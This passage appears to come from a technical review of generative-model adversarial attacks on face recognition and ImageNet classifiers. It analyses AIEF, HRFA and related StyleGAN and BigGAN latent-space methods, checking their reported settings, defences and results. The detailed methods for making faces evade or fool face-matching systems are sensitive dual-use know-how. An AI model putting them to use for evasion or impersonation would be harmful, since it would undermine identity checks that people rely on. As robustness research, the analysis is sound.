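The published settings are also hard to reconcile with the formula. Adam usually changes a number by no more than about its learning rate at each step. For faces, the learning rate for Δz was 0.005, so 100 steps can take an entry to about 0.5. If the weights are all positive and add up to 1, the changes to the 9,216 features can't add up to more than about 0.5, an average of about 0.00005 each. That is probably too little to produce the distortion Chen and colleagues report. Perhaps some weights became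 negative and Σσ came close to zero, which would make the normalised weights very large, or perhaps their program scaled the weights in some other way. The BigGAN settings look more reasonable, because a learning rate of 0.1 allows an average change of about 0.08 in each of 128 features whose typical size is 1.

### The test on faces

Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 attacked faces with StyleGAN and measured the FaceNet distance between each one and its original. A distance below 1.242 counts as a match. They repeated the test with only the highest-weighted features allowed to change. The average results are below. The RMSD values use their formula, which gives √3 times the usual figure.

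| Attack | Share of features changed | Face distance | RMSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIEF | 30% | 0.923 | 8.1 |
| AIEF | 50% | 1.295 | 9.9 |
| AIEF | 70% | 1.543 | 10.4 |
| AIEF | 100% | 1.620 | 13.0 |
| PGD | (changes pixels) | 1.633 | 1.3 |

The attack works on large images. With every feature available, it moves FaceNet as far as PGD does, but it distorts the pixels ten times as much. Chen and colleagues consider this acceptable because the change doesn't alter the crucial parts of the picture. Sen and colleagues' findings lend this some support, since their participants tolerated much larger changes in contrast than in noise. However, Chen and colleagues didn't ask anyone whether the attacked faces still looked like the same people.

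Chen and colleagues don't show whether the learned weights are responsible for this success. To test this, they would need to run the same attack with every σ fixed at 1 and compare the distortion at equal face distance. They compare AIEF only with PGD, which differs from it in almost every respect.

The rows with fewer features give some indirect evidence. Adding the last 30 per cent of the features raises the face distance by only 0.08 but the RMSD by 2.6, as one would expect if the low-weight features were poor ones. But the prediction loss gives no benefit for increasing the face distance beyond 1.6, and the attack had already reached 1.543, so even good features could not have added much.

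The results at the other end of the ranking are less favourable to the weights. If the weights had sorted the features well, changing the top 30 per cent should have produced the most face distance per unit of distortion. It produced the least, 0.11, compared with 0.13 for half the features and 0.15 for 70 per cent. Inversion error might explain this if the originals were photographs, because every row would then include the same initial error, which would affect the smallest change most.

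Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about how many features the attack needs. They say in their discussion of the results that most samples fool FaceNet when the share of features is above 0.5, but in the conclusion they say that the effective features account for "less than 50%" of the total. They may have had in mind a straight line between the first two rows, which crosses the matching threshold at about 47 per cent. However, that line describes the average face distance, not the share of faces that crossed the threshold.

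In either case, half of 9,216 is 4,608 features, so the weights haven't isolated a small group. A comparison with a random half would also help. Since relatively few directions in StyleGAN's code account for most of the image change, a random half of the features would normally still allow some movement along all of them. The attack may therefore work with half its features more because the code is redundant than because the weights identify the right ones.

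Chen and colleagues also found that features in the generator's middle layers received most of the weight, which they take as a sign that these features are the effective ones. The formula for σ suggests another explanation. Changes to the early layers tend to alter the pose or the shape of the face, and changes to the last layers alter colour across the whole picture. Both change many pixel values, so the image loss would reduce the weight on those layers even if the middle layers had no special importance to FaceNet.

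### Attacks that survive image processing

AIEF does better against defences that process the image before FaceNet receives it. Chen and colleagues tried three. One compresses the image with a version of JPEG designed to remove adversarial noise. Another resizes it at random and pads it with black. The third, pixel deflection, replaces randomly chosen pixels with neighbouring ones and then smooths the result.

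| Defence | AIEF, face distance | PGD, face distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.620 | 1.633 |
| JPEG | 1.617 | 0.992 |
| Random resizing and padding | 1.487 | 0.329 |
| Pixel deflection | 1.566 | 0.351 |

After any of the three defences, FaceNet again matches the average PGD face with its original, while the average AIEF face stays well beyond the threshold. This is good evidence that AIEF doesn't depend on fine noise, but much weaker evidence that the defences stop pixel attacks, because the PGD images weren't optimised to survive them.

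By January 2020, researchers had known for almost two years how to adapt attacks to defences. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) broke the pixel deflection defence on ImageNet photographs. They ran the defence unchanged in the forward pass and substituted an approximate gradient in the backward pass where the defence had no usable one. With no pixel value changing by more than 4/255, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0 per cent, and targeted attacks succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

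*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which the same two wrote with David Wagner, tests random resizing and padding as a defence. The defence's inventors had reported 32.8 per cent accuracy under their strongest attack and thought that an attack over many more random patterns would be computationally impossible. An attack that averaged the gradient over random resizings reduced accuracy to 0 per cent while changing each pixel by at most 0.031 of the range. Another attack defeated ordinary JPEG compression by computing gradients as if the compression left the image unchanged. None of these tests involved FaceNet, but there is no obvious reason the same adjustments would fail there.

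PGD's RMSD of 1.3 suggests another reason for its weakness. If PGD took the usual sign steps, a single step of length 1 on every pixel value would already give an RMSD of 1.73, so many values must have stayed the same. FaceNet works on a cropped and shrunken copy of the picture, and some ways of shrinking a picture skip most of its pixels. An attack that changed only the pixels that are kept would alter the full-size picture very little, and would stop working once a defence shifted the picture so that different pixels were kept.

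### The test on BigGAN

For object classification, Chen and colleagues used BigGAN to attack ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, all trained on ImageNet. The pictures showed goldfinches, eagles, Blenheim spaniels and steel arch bridges, which they say are the only four classes the public BigGAN model could generate. The prediction loss was the probability of the correct class. The attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on each network. In the printed examples, the object stays recognisable while its shape or background changes, and ResNet-152 labels the goldfinch a quill pen and the spaniel a chain saw.

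This test gives even less information about the weights, because they could not differ as much. In the face attack, the learning rate for σ was 0.2, so a weight could fall from 1 to 0 in five steps. For BigGAN it was 0.01. If the attack again ran for 100 iterations, a weight could go no lower than 0 and no higher than 2, and could reach those limits only if its gradient kept the same sign throughout. The BigGAN attack was therefore closer to an unweighted one, and it still succeeded.

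### The same attack without weights

HRFA stands for High-Resolution Feature-based Attack. Four of its five authors had also worked on AIEF, and it keeps the same generators and two of the same victim models. The search now adjusts the code z directly with Adam, to minimise

L = ‖g(z) − x₀‖₂ + λ · L_net

where L_net is the prediction loss. This is close to the generic attack loop described at the start, with λ on the other term. There are no weights, and Ye and colleagues don't mention coupling. They still say that earlier feature-based attacks produced only low-resolution images, but offer no reason.

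The simpler method handles coupling better in one respect, because its image loss acts on the code and so corrects for overlap, which AIEF's weights can't do reliably. This loss is an unsquared distance, so both terms grow in proportion to the size of the change. The value of λ therefore mainly determines whether the attack leaves the starting point at all, and the stopping rule determines how far it goes.

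For faces, Ye and colleagues took 3,000 real photographs from CelebA-HQ, found a StyleGAN code for each, and began the attack from that code. The evasion rate is the percentage of attacked images that the victim gets wrong after the defence has processed them. The mean filter replaces each pixel with an average of its surroundings.

| Measure | HRFA | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion rate, mean filter | 93.97% | 6.34% |
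| Evasion rate, pixel deflection | 58.20% | 12.60% |
| Evasion rate, JPEG | 99.57% | 94.93% |
| Face distance, mean filter | 1.35 | 0.78 |
| Face distance, pixel deflection | 1.14 | 0.77 |
| Face distance, JPEG | 1.52 | 1.44 |
| SSIM with the original | 0.757 | 0.465 |

The evasion rates below are for HRFA, PGD and C&W on BigGAN-generated images of goldfinches and bald eagles. C&W, an attack by Carlini and Wagner, looks for a very small pixel change.

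| Victim and defence | HRFA | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, mean filter | 99.56% | 43.61% | 38.45% |
| DenseNet, pixel deflection | 97.47% | 52.88% | 31.54% |
| DenseNet, JPEG | 91.67% | 91.70% | 40.31% |
| ResNet-152, mean filter | 100.00% | 76.60% | 71.89% |
| ResNet-152, pixel deflection | 99.85% | 43.63% | 24.67% |
| ResNet-152, JPEG | 99.95% | 57.29% | 23.92% |

HRFA does better than the other attacks in every case except DenseNet with JPEG, where it ties with PGD. Ye and colleagues again did not adapt the pixel attacks to the defences, and they stopped every attack as soon as the victim model misclassified the image. A defence can easily move an image back across the decision boundary if it has only just crossed it, which particularly handicaps C&W. They also give no error rate for unattacked images after the same processing, so the mean filter may have caused some of the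 errors.

### How loud was PGD?

The similarity scores suggest that HRFA changes a face less visibly than PGD does. This is surprising because, in the January results, PGD's distortion was a tenth of AIEF's. The difference seems to come from PGD's settings.

On an evenly coloured patch, noise with variance v reduces SSIM to c₂/(v + c₂). For pixel values up to 255, c₂ is usually 58.5, so a score of 0.465 requires a variance of about 67, or a typical pixel change of about 8. Patches with more texture would need stronger noise to get the same score. PGD's typical change in January was 1.316/√3, or 0.76, so the October version was at least ten times as strong. The January version was still strong enough to take FaceNet to a distance of 1.633. By the same formula, its images would have scored about 0.99, far above HRFA's 0.757.

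In January, JPEG brought the average PGD face back to a distance of 0.992, a clear match. In October, when the noise was stronger, the average distance after JPEG was 1.44, so PGD's earlier failure against JPEG was at least partly because its noise was weaker. The mean filter and pixel deflection still removed most of the stronger noise's effect, so the smoothness of HRFA's changes probably does help against those two defenses.

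### Was anything lost with the weights?

Ye and colleagues don't compare HRFA with AIEF, and the two versions differ in more than the weights.

| Setting for faces | AIEF, January 2020 | HRFA, October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| What the search adjusts | A weight and a change per feature | The code |
| How it uses the two losses | In alternation | Added together |
| Maximum iterations | 100 | 1,000 |
| PGD step length | 1 | 2 |
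| FaceNet matching threshold | 1.242 | 1.1 |
| Reported distortion | RMSD | SSIM |

The lower threshold makes success easier. Schroff and colleagues chose 1.242 by cross-validation on a standard test set. The 1.1 threshold comes from an illustration with a few faces in different poses and lighting, where it happened to separate every pair correctly. With pixel deflection, HRFA's average distance is 1.14, which falls between the two thresholds, so many faces that counted as successes in October would have failed under January's threshold of 1.242.

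The two versions share only two measurements, the face distances after JPEG and after pixel deflection. AIEF scored 1.617 and 1.566, and HRFA scored 1.52 and 1.14. On these figures AIEF, the version with weights, withstood both defenses better. But AIEF's image loss couldn't act on the code directly, so its changes may have been larger. We can't check this because one version reports RMSD and the other SSIM.

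Ye and colleagues also don't say which of StyleGAN's codes they searched. They describe z as the noise that a generator takes as input, which would mean 512 features, whereas AIEF changed 9,216. If they did search that input, the revision might have avoided the problem of many features by using a shorter code.

HRFA shows that a search can attack 1024×1024 faces and 512×512 photographs without learning which features to change. The BigGAN result is more useful here because AIEF had left open whether plain gradient steps would work on that generator. They do, at least for two kinds of bird. However, Ye and colleagues give no distortion figure for these pictures, and Chen and colleagues had expected coupling to make distortion worse.

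### Other ways to treat the features

Other attacks on large images also work without learned weights, including the one by Poursaeed and colleagues, which came before AIEF. In March 2020, Sun and colleagues' Type I attack already added an image loss to a second term and followed the gradient of the sum through StyleGAN's latent code. The attack changed the balance between the terms during the run, first letting the face become a different person and then pulling it back.

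A more recent example is BoundStyle, an attack from *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) designed to be fast enough for adversarial training of face-recognition models. It looks for a change δ to the latent code of StyleGAN3, a later version of the generator, that makes the attacked face dissimilar to another photograph of the same person. After each gradient step, it scales δ back if its 2-norm exceeds a fixed limit. All features count equally towards this limit. Before the attack, Shapira and colleagues adjust the generator to reproduce the photograph being attacked more accurately. BoundStyle runs about 9.5 times as fast as DiffPrivate, the strongest earlier attack of this kind. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) likewise optimises a whole latent code, with a soft limit on the largest pixel change.

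Shapira and colleagues also suggest that if a defence such as JPEG compression or a similar filter sharply reduces an attack's success, the attack probably relied on imperceptible pixel changes and not on the visible edit. By this reasoning, AIEF's changes are almost entirely visible, since its face distance hardly falls under any filter. HRFA's larger drop under pixel deflection suggests that some of its effect on FaceNet came from fine detail.

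An attacker can also set the weights beforehand. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, 2022) limits the search to five directions in StyleGAN's code and gives each its own maximum change εᵢ. The changes δᵢ have to satisfy Σ(δᵢ/εᵢ)² ≤ 1. If a gradient step breaks this rule, the projection divides each δᵢ by 1 + μ/εᵢ², with μ just large enough to satisfy it again, so the changes with the tightest limits shrink by the largest factor. These fixed limits serve the same purpose as AIEF's weights, and the attack can't drift towards features that have no effect, because the five directions correspond to known changes in the face. However, someone has to find those directions and choose the limits first.

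*Explaining in Style* (2021) centers on the victim's response, which AIEF's weights do not include. It trains a StyleGAN together with a classifier, so that the generator's style channels include attributes relevant to the classifier, and then searches for the individual channels that affect the classifier's output. The method is meant to explain the classifier's decisions, but an attacker could use the same list of channels.

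The choice of code may matter more than how its features are weighted. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (2021) describes attacks that paste a generated patch, shaped like glasses frames, onto a face so that the victim model identifies it as another person. With StyleGAN2, searching the input code Z or the generator's noise inputs produced no effective patches, even with full access to the victim model, but searching W+ and the noise together succeeded. Progressive GAN also worked poorly for the attack, although it too was trained on photographs of faces.

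The StyleGAN2 comparison is some of the best evidence that the structure of the latent code can stop a plain gradient search, because it holds the generator and the task constant. W+ may do better than Z partly because it has 18 times as many numbers to adjust. That would still be evidence against the idea that having many features makes an attack fail.

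## Can the attacker change only some levels of the generator?

In W+, each layer of StyleGAN has its own copy of w, so an attacker can change only some of the copies. Changing six of the 18 copies means changing 3,072 numbers instead of 9,216, and the attacker can pick the six in advance without learning any weights. Choosing among layers is useful only if they affect the image in different ways.

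### Why early layers set the shape

StyleGAN starts from a 4×4 grid of numbers and repeatedly doubles its width and height. In a 1024×1024 face, each cell of that first grid corresponds to a block of 256×256 pixels, so a change there can turn the head but can hardly place a single freckle. In the last layers the grid is as large as the picture, and each convolution mixes a cell only with its immediate neighbours. Changes in these layers can alter colour and fine texture, but too few layers remain after them to move an eye.

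The same reasoning applies to any generator that enlarges its grid step by step. StyleGAN sharpens the division by normalising each feature map x before a style acts on it:

AdaIN(x, y) = y_s · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + y_b

Here μ(x) and σ(x) are the map's mean and standard deviation, and y_s and y_b are the two style numbers for that map. The normalisation removes the scale and offset that the previous style set. Karras and colleagues point out that each style therefore controls only one convolution before the next style overrides it. During training, they also generated most images from two codes, switching from one to the other at a random layer, so that the network couldn't rely on neighbouring layers having matching styles.

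Copying some of the styles from one face to another showed what each level does. The four layers at 4×4 and 8×8 carried over the pose, face shape, general hairstyle and glasses. The four at 16×16 and 32×32 carried over smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open. The other ten layers, from 64×64 upwards, mainly changed the colours and fine texture.

A StyleGAN that stops at 256×256 lacks only the last four of these layers, so a higher resolution adds only fine features. An attacker who wants to change the shape of a face can therefore use the same eight layers at either resolution.

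### How well do the levels separate?

Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019), in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, tested which layers control which properties of the picture in a 14-layer StyleGAN that generates 256×256 pictures of bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms. For each property, such as indoor lighting, they scored 500,000 generated pictures with a classifier and fitted a flat boundary between the latent codes of the 2,000 highest-scoring pictures and those of the 2,000 lowest. They then moved 1,000 new codes in the direction that should increase the property, one layer at a time, and recorded how much the score rose for each layer.

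They also showed edited pictures to 20 people, who chose the most suitable group of layers for each kind of change.

| Kind of change | Layers that control it | Choices that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Layout of the room | 1–2 | 95% |
| Objects | 3–6 | 90% |
| Attributes, such as lighting | 7–12 | 85% |
| Colour scheme | 13–14 | 75% |

Choosing the right layers can undo some of the mixing between attributes. When Yang and colleagues increased the indoor lighting at all 14 layers, the furniture changed too, but it stayed the same when they increased the lighting only at layers 7 to 12. The evidence is a set of example pictures, with no count of how often the side effects disappeared.

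Features on the same level can still be mixed. For example, increasing the indoor lighting also changed the natural lighting, and no choice of layers would prevent that. Features on different levels can also overlap in the image-cost matrix M, because turning a head and changing its skin tone affect many of the same pixels.

BigGAN has a similar hierarchy. In a 256×256 version with 12 convolutional layers, Yang and colleagues found that a push at the last six layers changed scene attributes more than a push at the first six or at all 12. Changing more layers can therefore have less effect even without a victim model, if the direction of the change is already fixed.

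### Styles and noise in StyleGAN

Poursaeed and colleagues, who attacked 1024×1024 faces two months before AIEF, used this hierarchy. They changed two sets of StyleGAN variables, the style numbers y and the noise η. The noise for each layer is a single-channel image of random values, which the layer scales separately for each feature map and adds to that map. It determines details such as the exact position of individual hairs, but does not change the pose or the person's identity. A 1024×1024 face has about 10,000 style numbers and about 2.8 million noise values.

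At each step, Poursaeed and colleagues update one or both sets:

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ − ε · sign(∇_y J(f(g(yₜ, ηₜ)), c))

ηₜ₊₁ = ηₜ − δ · sign(∇_η J(f(g(yₜ, ηₜ)), c))

J is the classifier's loss for label c, so lowering it makes the classifier more likely to predict c. In a targeted attack, c is the label the attacker wants. In an untargeted attack, it is the label to which the classifier initially gave the lowest probability, which worked better than moving away from the original label. The step is the same as PGD's, except that it changes different variables and is not followed by a projection. The attack stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake.

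They counted the steps needed on 1,000 randomly chosen images. LSUN is a collection of photographs of scenes and objects.

| Variables changed | LSUN, targeted | LSUN, untargeted | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 9.1 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| Noise | 4.5 | 3.7 | 6.2 |

The noise attack needs fewer steps than the style attack, but each step is much larger. In the untargeted LSUN attack, the step size was 0.004 for style (ε) and 0.2 for noise (δ). Over the average number of steps, a style value could change by at most about 0.03 and a noise value by at most about 0.74. Poursaeed and colleagues acknowledge that the different step sizes make a fair comparison difficult.

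The human study gives better evidence about the pictures. Majority votes matched the intended label for 98.7 per cent of the style images and 99.7 per cent of the noise images. In a second test, workers judged 70.8 per cent of the style images and 74.3 per cent of the noise images to be real photographs, compared with 74.7 per cent of unaltered StyleGAN images. The noise attack did less visible damage than the style attack, even though it can change hundreds of times as many features. This counts against the idea that changing many features is enough to spoil a picture.

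The style images lowered the accuracy of the certified ImageNet defence from 63.1 to 21.7 per cent, while the noise images lowered it to 37.8 per cent. This defence uses randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common prediction. One would expect this gap if the random noise masked fine changes more easily than coarse ones.

Poursaeed and colleagues could also restrict either attack to part of the generator. They show examples where the attack changes only the first six, the middle six or the last six of 18 layers. Changing the early layers alters the scene substantially, while changing the late ones alters finer details. They give no step counts or success rates for each group, so we can't tell from the examples whether restricting the layers makes the attack easier. It's also unclear how they divided the layers for some scenes, because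 the bedroom generator that Karras and colleagues describe produces 256×256 pictures and so would have 14 layers, not 18.

AIEF gave more weight to the middle layers when attacking FaceNet. *Variational Model Inversion Attacks* (2022) describes an attack that tries to reconstruct the faces a classifier was trained on. In its search, StyleGAN's layers 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 were the most important for identity. That search did not have to preserve an original picture, so the difference is consistent with the suspicion that AIEF's image loss, rather than FaceNet, moved weight away from the early layers.

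### Changing the activations inside BigGAN

Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, measured how large a change each part of a generator needs. They used a 512×512 BigGAN and, instead of changing the code, added a perturbation to the activations at 18 points between the input and the final picture. If gᵢ is one layer and a is its input, the altered layer returns

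gᵢ(a) + σᵢ ⊙ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the perturbation, σᵢ contains the usual standard deviation of each activation, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. Without σᵢ, a shift of 0.5 would be moderate for an activation that ranges from −1 to 1 but enormous for one that ranges from −0.1 to 0.1. These standard deviations act as fixed weights that the attacker can measure beforehand. They correct for differences in scale between activations, but not for overlap between the image changes they cause.

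This attack has far more latent features than any discussed so far. Based on the layer sizes in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), the first six points have about 0.6 million activations, the middle six 8.7 million and the last six 60 million. The total is 87 times the number of pixel values in the image.

For each picture, Dunn and colleagues chose a wrong label at random and searched for a perturbation that made the classifier give that label. Five people voted on whether the original picture showed the intended class and whether the altered one still did. The voters rejected more than a quarter of the originals, a failure of the generator rather than the attack. When the attack could use all 18 points, it found a suitable perturbation for more than 80 per cent of the starting pictures on every classifier.

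The table below gives the average magnitude of the perturbations, measured as the 2-norm of all the pᵢ together. Two of the classifiers are ResNet-50 models trained adversarially, one against attacks that limit the 2-norm of the perturbation and the other against attacks that limit the change to each pixel value.

| Classifier | All 18 | First 6 | Middle 6 | Last 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained against 2-norm attacks | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
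| ResNet-50, trained against per-pixel attacks | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |
| EfficientNet | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

A magnitude of 22 spread over 8.7 million activations changes each one by less than 1 per cent of its standard deviation. But the magnitude measures the change inside the generator, not the distortion of the picture, so we can't tell from the table which layers distort the picture least when changed.

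For three of the classifiers, the attack needed a perturbation magnitude of about 36 when it could change all 18 points, but only about 22 when it was limited to the middle six of them. The search over all 18 points also covered these smaller perturbations but failed to find them. For the ordinary ResNet-50, adding the other 12 points made no difference.

### Why the smaller set won

Part of the explanation is how the search limits the size of the perturbation. The limit starts at 1, and after every step the search multiplies it by 1.03 and adds 0.1. The search scales down any perturbation that exceeds the limit and stops at the first success. The limit passes 4.2 after about 19 steps, 22 after 60 and 36 after 75.

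The reported magnitude therefore depends on how long the search takes. Suppose a successful perturbation of magnitude 20 exists, but the search hasn't found its direction by the time the limit reaches 20. Because the limit keeps growing, the search may first succeed with a larger, less efficient perturbation. If the perturbation fills the limit throughout, the difference between magnitudes of 22 and 36 is only about 15 steps.

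The optimiser adds to the problem. Dunn and colleagues used Adam, which tends to move every activation by a similar amount, regardless of how much it affects the classifier. With their learning rate of 0.03, one step over 69 million activations could have a magnitude of about 250, far above the limit. Scaling it down leaves a tiny change spread almost evenly over the generator. Since the last six points contain 87 per cent of the activations, they account for about 87 per cent of the squared magnitude, even when they are nearly useless for fooling the classifier.

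A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Let sₖ be group k's share of the activations and mₖ the magnitude it needs by itself. If the groups' effects on the classifier simply add up, an evenly spread perturbation needs a total magnitude of

R_even = 1 / Σₖ (√sₖ / mₖ),

while the best division between the groups needs only

R_best = 1 / √( Σₖ 1/mₖ² ).

| Classifier | Even spread | Reported for all 18 | Best division |
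|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained against 2-norm attacks | 38 | 36 | 18 |
| ResNet-50, trained against per-pixel attacks | 35 | 35 | 17 |
| EfficientNet | 18 | 36 | 16 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 4.7 | 4.2 | 3.7 |

The assumption of even spreading predicts the reported magnitude well for the three versions of ResNet-50, but not for EfficientNet. For EfficientNet, the last six points are almost as useful as the middle six, so including them should have done little harm. The calculation ignores interference between changes at different layers, which may explain the discrepancy.

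Restricting the layers helps for the same reason that removing the 99 poor features helped in the earlier example. It stops a badly scaled search from using most of its allowed change on features that have little effect. An attacker could get a similar benefit by setting a separate limit for each group, without giving up any features.

Choosing the wrong layers increases the required magnitude far more than including too many. Against the ordinary ResNet-50, an attack on only the first six points needed a magnitude of 89, 21 times that needed with the full set. After the middle six, the next best group depended on the classifier. It was the last six for the two ordinary classifiers and the first six for the two with adversarial training.

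An attacker may still have reasons to use a less efficient group of layers. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (*Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, 2021) used only the first six layers of the same 512×512 generator, because those layers control features that people can name. They wanted to test whether a classifier had learned to rely on something irrelevant, such as using a cloudy sky to tell a castle from a palace, and changing the texture would not have shown that. They did not penalize the size of the perturbation, but it started at zero and grew slowly enough to be acceptably small when the classifier failed.

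### Pixel-robust classifiers

Adversarial training against pixel attacks made ResNet-50 much more robust to changes in the generator's late layers, where the magnitude needed to fool it rose from 7.4 to 141 or 102. But in the first six layers the magnitude fell from 89 to 33 or 29, so coarse changes about a third as large were enough to fool the classifier.

Dunn and colleagues suggest that an ordinary classifier relies mostly on fine features such as texture. Adversarial training teaches it to ignore them, so it relies more on coarse features, some of which are also unreliable. The adversarially trained classifiers are less accurate on ImageNet to begin with (55 to 58 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for the ordinary one), which might make their answers easier to change. But lower accuracy can't explain why the middle and late layers became harder to use.

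On MNIST digits, the same training helped against changes in the late layers but did almost nothing against changes in the early ones. Dunn and colleagues attribute this partly to the small size of the images, whose coarsest and finest features are close in scale. By this account, a high-resolution generator gives the attacker a wider choice of levels, an advantage of large images that Chen and colleagues leave out of their explanation.

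The method doesn't need a generator with a separate code for each layer. Dunn and colleagues also applied it to a 512×512 Progressive GAN, where the code enters only at the first layer, and made a classifier assign ten chosen attributes to each face, including baldness, blond hair and a necktie. They inspected these pictures themselves, without independent judges.

### From the code to the pixels

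A pixel attack is the limiting case of moving to later and later layers. Čermák and Adam (2021), in *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers*, make this explicit by cutting the decoder into two parts, D₁ and D₂. Starting from the code z₀ of the original, they look for a perturbation p that minimises

distance( D₂(D₁(z₀) + p), D₂(D₁(z₀)) )

while the classifier still gets the altered picture wrong. If D₁ does nothing, p changes the code. If D₂ does nothing, p changes the pixels.

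The search begins with a picture that the classifier already gets wrong and brings it closer to the original:

1. Take a gradient step that reduces the distance.
2. If the classifier now answers correctly, go back along the step by repeated halving until it errs again.
3. If step 2 was needed, move p slightly away from the boundary before the next gradient step.

This resembles HopSkipJumpAttack, but with access to the gradients. Here too, every intermediate result fools the classifier, so only the distance matters.

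For a given picture, moving the cut to a later layer can't raise the lowest possible distance, because the attacker can reproduce any change made at an earlier layer by setting the later activations to the values it would have produced. A pixel attack should therefore get closest to the original. This held in untargeted attacks on an ordinary MNIST classifier, where the C&W pixel attack reached an average 2-norm of 7.85 and the decoder attack reached 15.28. Any advantage of working at an earlier layer must be in how the changes look or how easily a search can find them.

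Čermák and Adam also minimised the Wasserstein distance, which measures the work needed to rearrange the brightness of one picture into that of another, as if it were a pile of sand. Moving a pen stroke sideways by one pixel gives a small Wasserstein distance but a large 2-norm. Their attack reduced the average Wasserstein distance to 0.08, compared with 1.77 for C&W, although its 2-norm rose to 20.87.

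They could use this distance only on MNIST, because the calculation needs a number for every pair of pixels. That is about 615,000 numbers for a 28×28 digit and 268 million for a 128×128 picture. On ImageNet they went back to the 2-norm. Image size was an obstacle here because of the distance measure, not because of coupled features.

The ImageNet results are a few hand-picked images of animals that EfficientNet labels as broccoli. Perturbing the first intermediate layer turned a bird completely black against a uniform background. Perturbing the second made changes such as a longer beak or lighter grass, and perturbing the third gave something close to pixel noise. Čermák and Adam recommend the intermediate layers as a compromise, since a small change to a layer near the latent code can alter what the picture shows.

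The early layers were also harder to search. The attack started from a picture of broccoli, and the choice of picture strongly affected the result when the attack perturbed the first layer. One picture left a white tint on the finished animal. At the third layer, the choice made almost no difference. The search through the early layers probably stopped at different local solutions, so the distances it found there may be well above the minimum.

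Čermák and Adam argue that their decoder attacks are also harder to detect, because they change fewer of the picture's lowest-order bits. In untargeted attacks on the ordinary MNIST classifier, the decoder attacks changed 14 to 19 per cent of these bits and C&W changed 32 per cent. But this advantage disappeared on a classifier with adversarial training against per-pixel attacks, where the decoder attacks changed 15 to 17 per cent and C&W changed 16 per cent.

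### Reducing the search to one number

Once the attacker has chosen the layers, the search can be very simple. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) describes a method that blends the styles of two classes at a fixed set of layers. It generates a picture, finds the wrong classes that the classifier ranks highest, and mixes in the style of one of them by a fraction λ between 0 and 1. A binary search over λ looks for a misclassified picture that stays within set limits on SSIM and 2-norm. If this fails, the method tries the next class.

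This attack adjusts a single number for each pair of classes and needs only the classifier's confidence scores, so it works without gradients. But it can reach only the pictures along one line through the latent code, and the best attack may lie elsewhere. *Assessing Neural Network Robustness via Adversarial Pivotal Tuning* (2022) instead adjusts the weights of StyleGAN-XL, a version trained on ImageNet, to use the generator's full capacity. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) changes individual style channels, which gives finer control than changing a whole layer but requires finding the useful channels first.

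## Can attributes, regions or frequency bands replace the full set of features?

Finding the useful style channels means testing thousands of them. An attacker can instead decide beforehand to change only a named attribute such as age, one part of the picture, its fine detail or its overall style. Changing a few attributes is enough to fool a simple two-class classifier, but changing one is almost never enough to make a face pass as another particular person. Some attacks that look tightly restricted still adjust a great many numbers.

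### Named attributes

Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, changed between one and six attributes of a face. Their main generator, a Fader Network, takes a photograph and a list of attribute values. During training, a second network predicts the attributes from the encoder's output, and the encoder learns to leave them out, so the decoder has to rely on the values the user supplies. The attack keeps the encoder's output fixed and uses the victim model's gradient to adjust only the attribute values, within a range of −3 to 3.

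Joshi and colleagues enlarged 178×178 crops of CelebA photographs to 256×256. The classifier under attack labelled faces as male or female, and they give its normal accuracy as 99.7 per cent in one place and 95.6 per cent in another. The table shows its accuracy on 500 attacked faces. For the last column, they tried ten random settings of the same attributes and kept the one with the highest loss.

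| Generator | Free attributes | Gradient search | Best of ten random tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fader Network | Eyeglasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Fader Network | Age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| Fader Network | Nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Fader Network | Eyeglasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3.0% | 89.0% |
| Fader Network | Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| Fader Network | Eyeglasses, age, smile | 3.0% | 87.0% |
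| Three in series | Eyeglasses, age, nose shape | 18.0% | 55.6% |
| Three in series | Age, nose shape, eye shape | 20.0% | 93.0% |
| AttGAN | Eyeglasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| AttGAN | The same five and eyebrows | 39.4% | 40.4% |

With a single Fader Network, changing three attribute values is enough to make the victim model misclassify nearly every face. Joshi and colleagues conclude that attacks are stronger when they use more attributes. The same pattern held for an age classifier, whose accuracy was between 48 and 70 per cent under attacks with one attribute and between 7 and 28 per cent with three attributes in one network.

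The AttGAN rows are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they seem. AttGAN is another attribute editor, and adding eyebrows to its five attributes cut the victim's accuracy by 31 points. But ten random tries with the original five had already done better than the gradient search did with all six. The gradient search evidently missed many successful attacks with five attributes, so much of the apparent gain from the sixth may come from the search becoming easier.

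Putting the networks in series can also weaken the attack. Changing nose shape alone reduced accuracy to 14 per cent, but changing nose shape, age and eyeglasses together reduced it only to 18 per cent. This is probably because each network rebuilds the whole picture, even when its attribute stays the same. Joshi and colleagues note that the results are less sharp because the errors accumulate.

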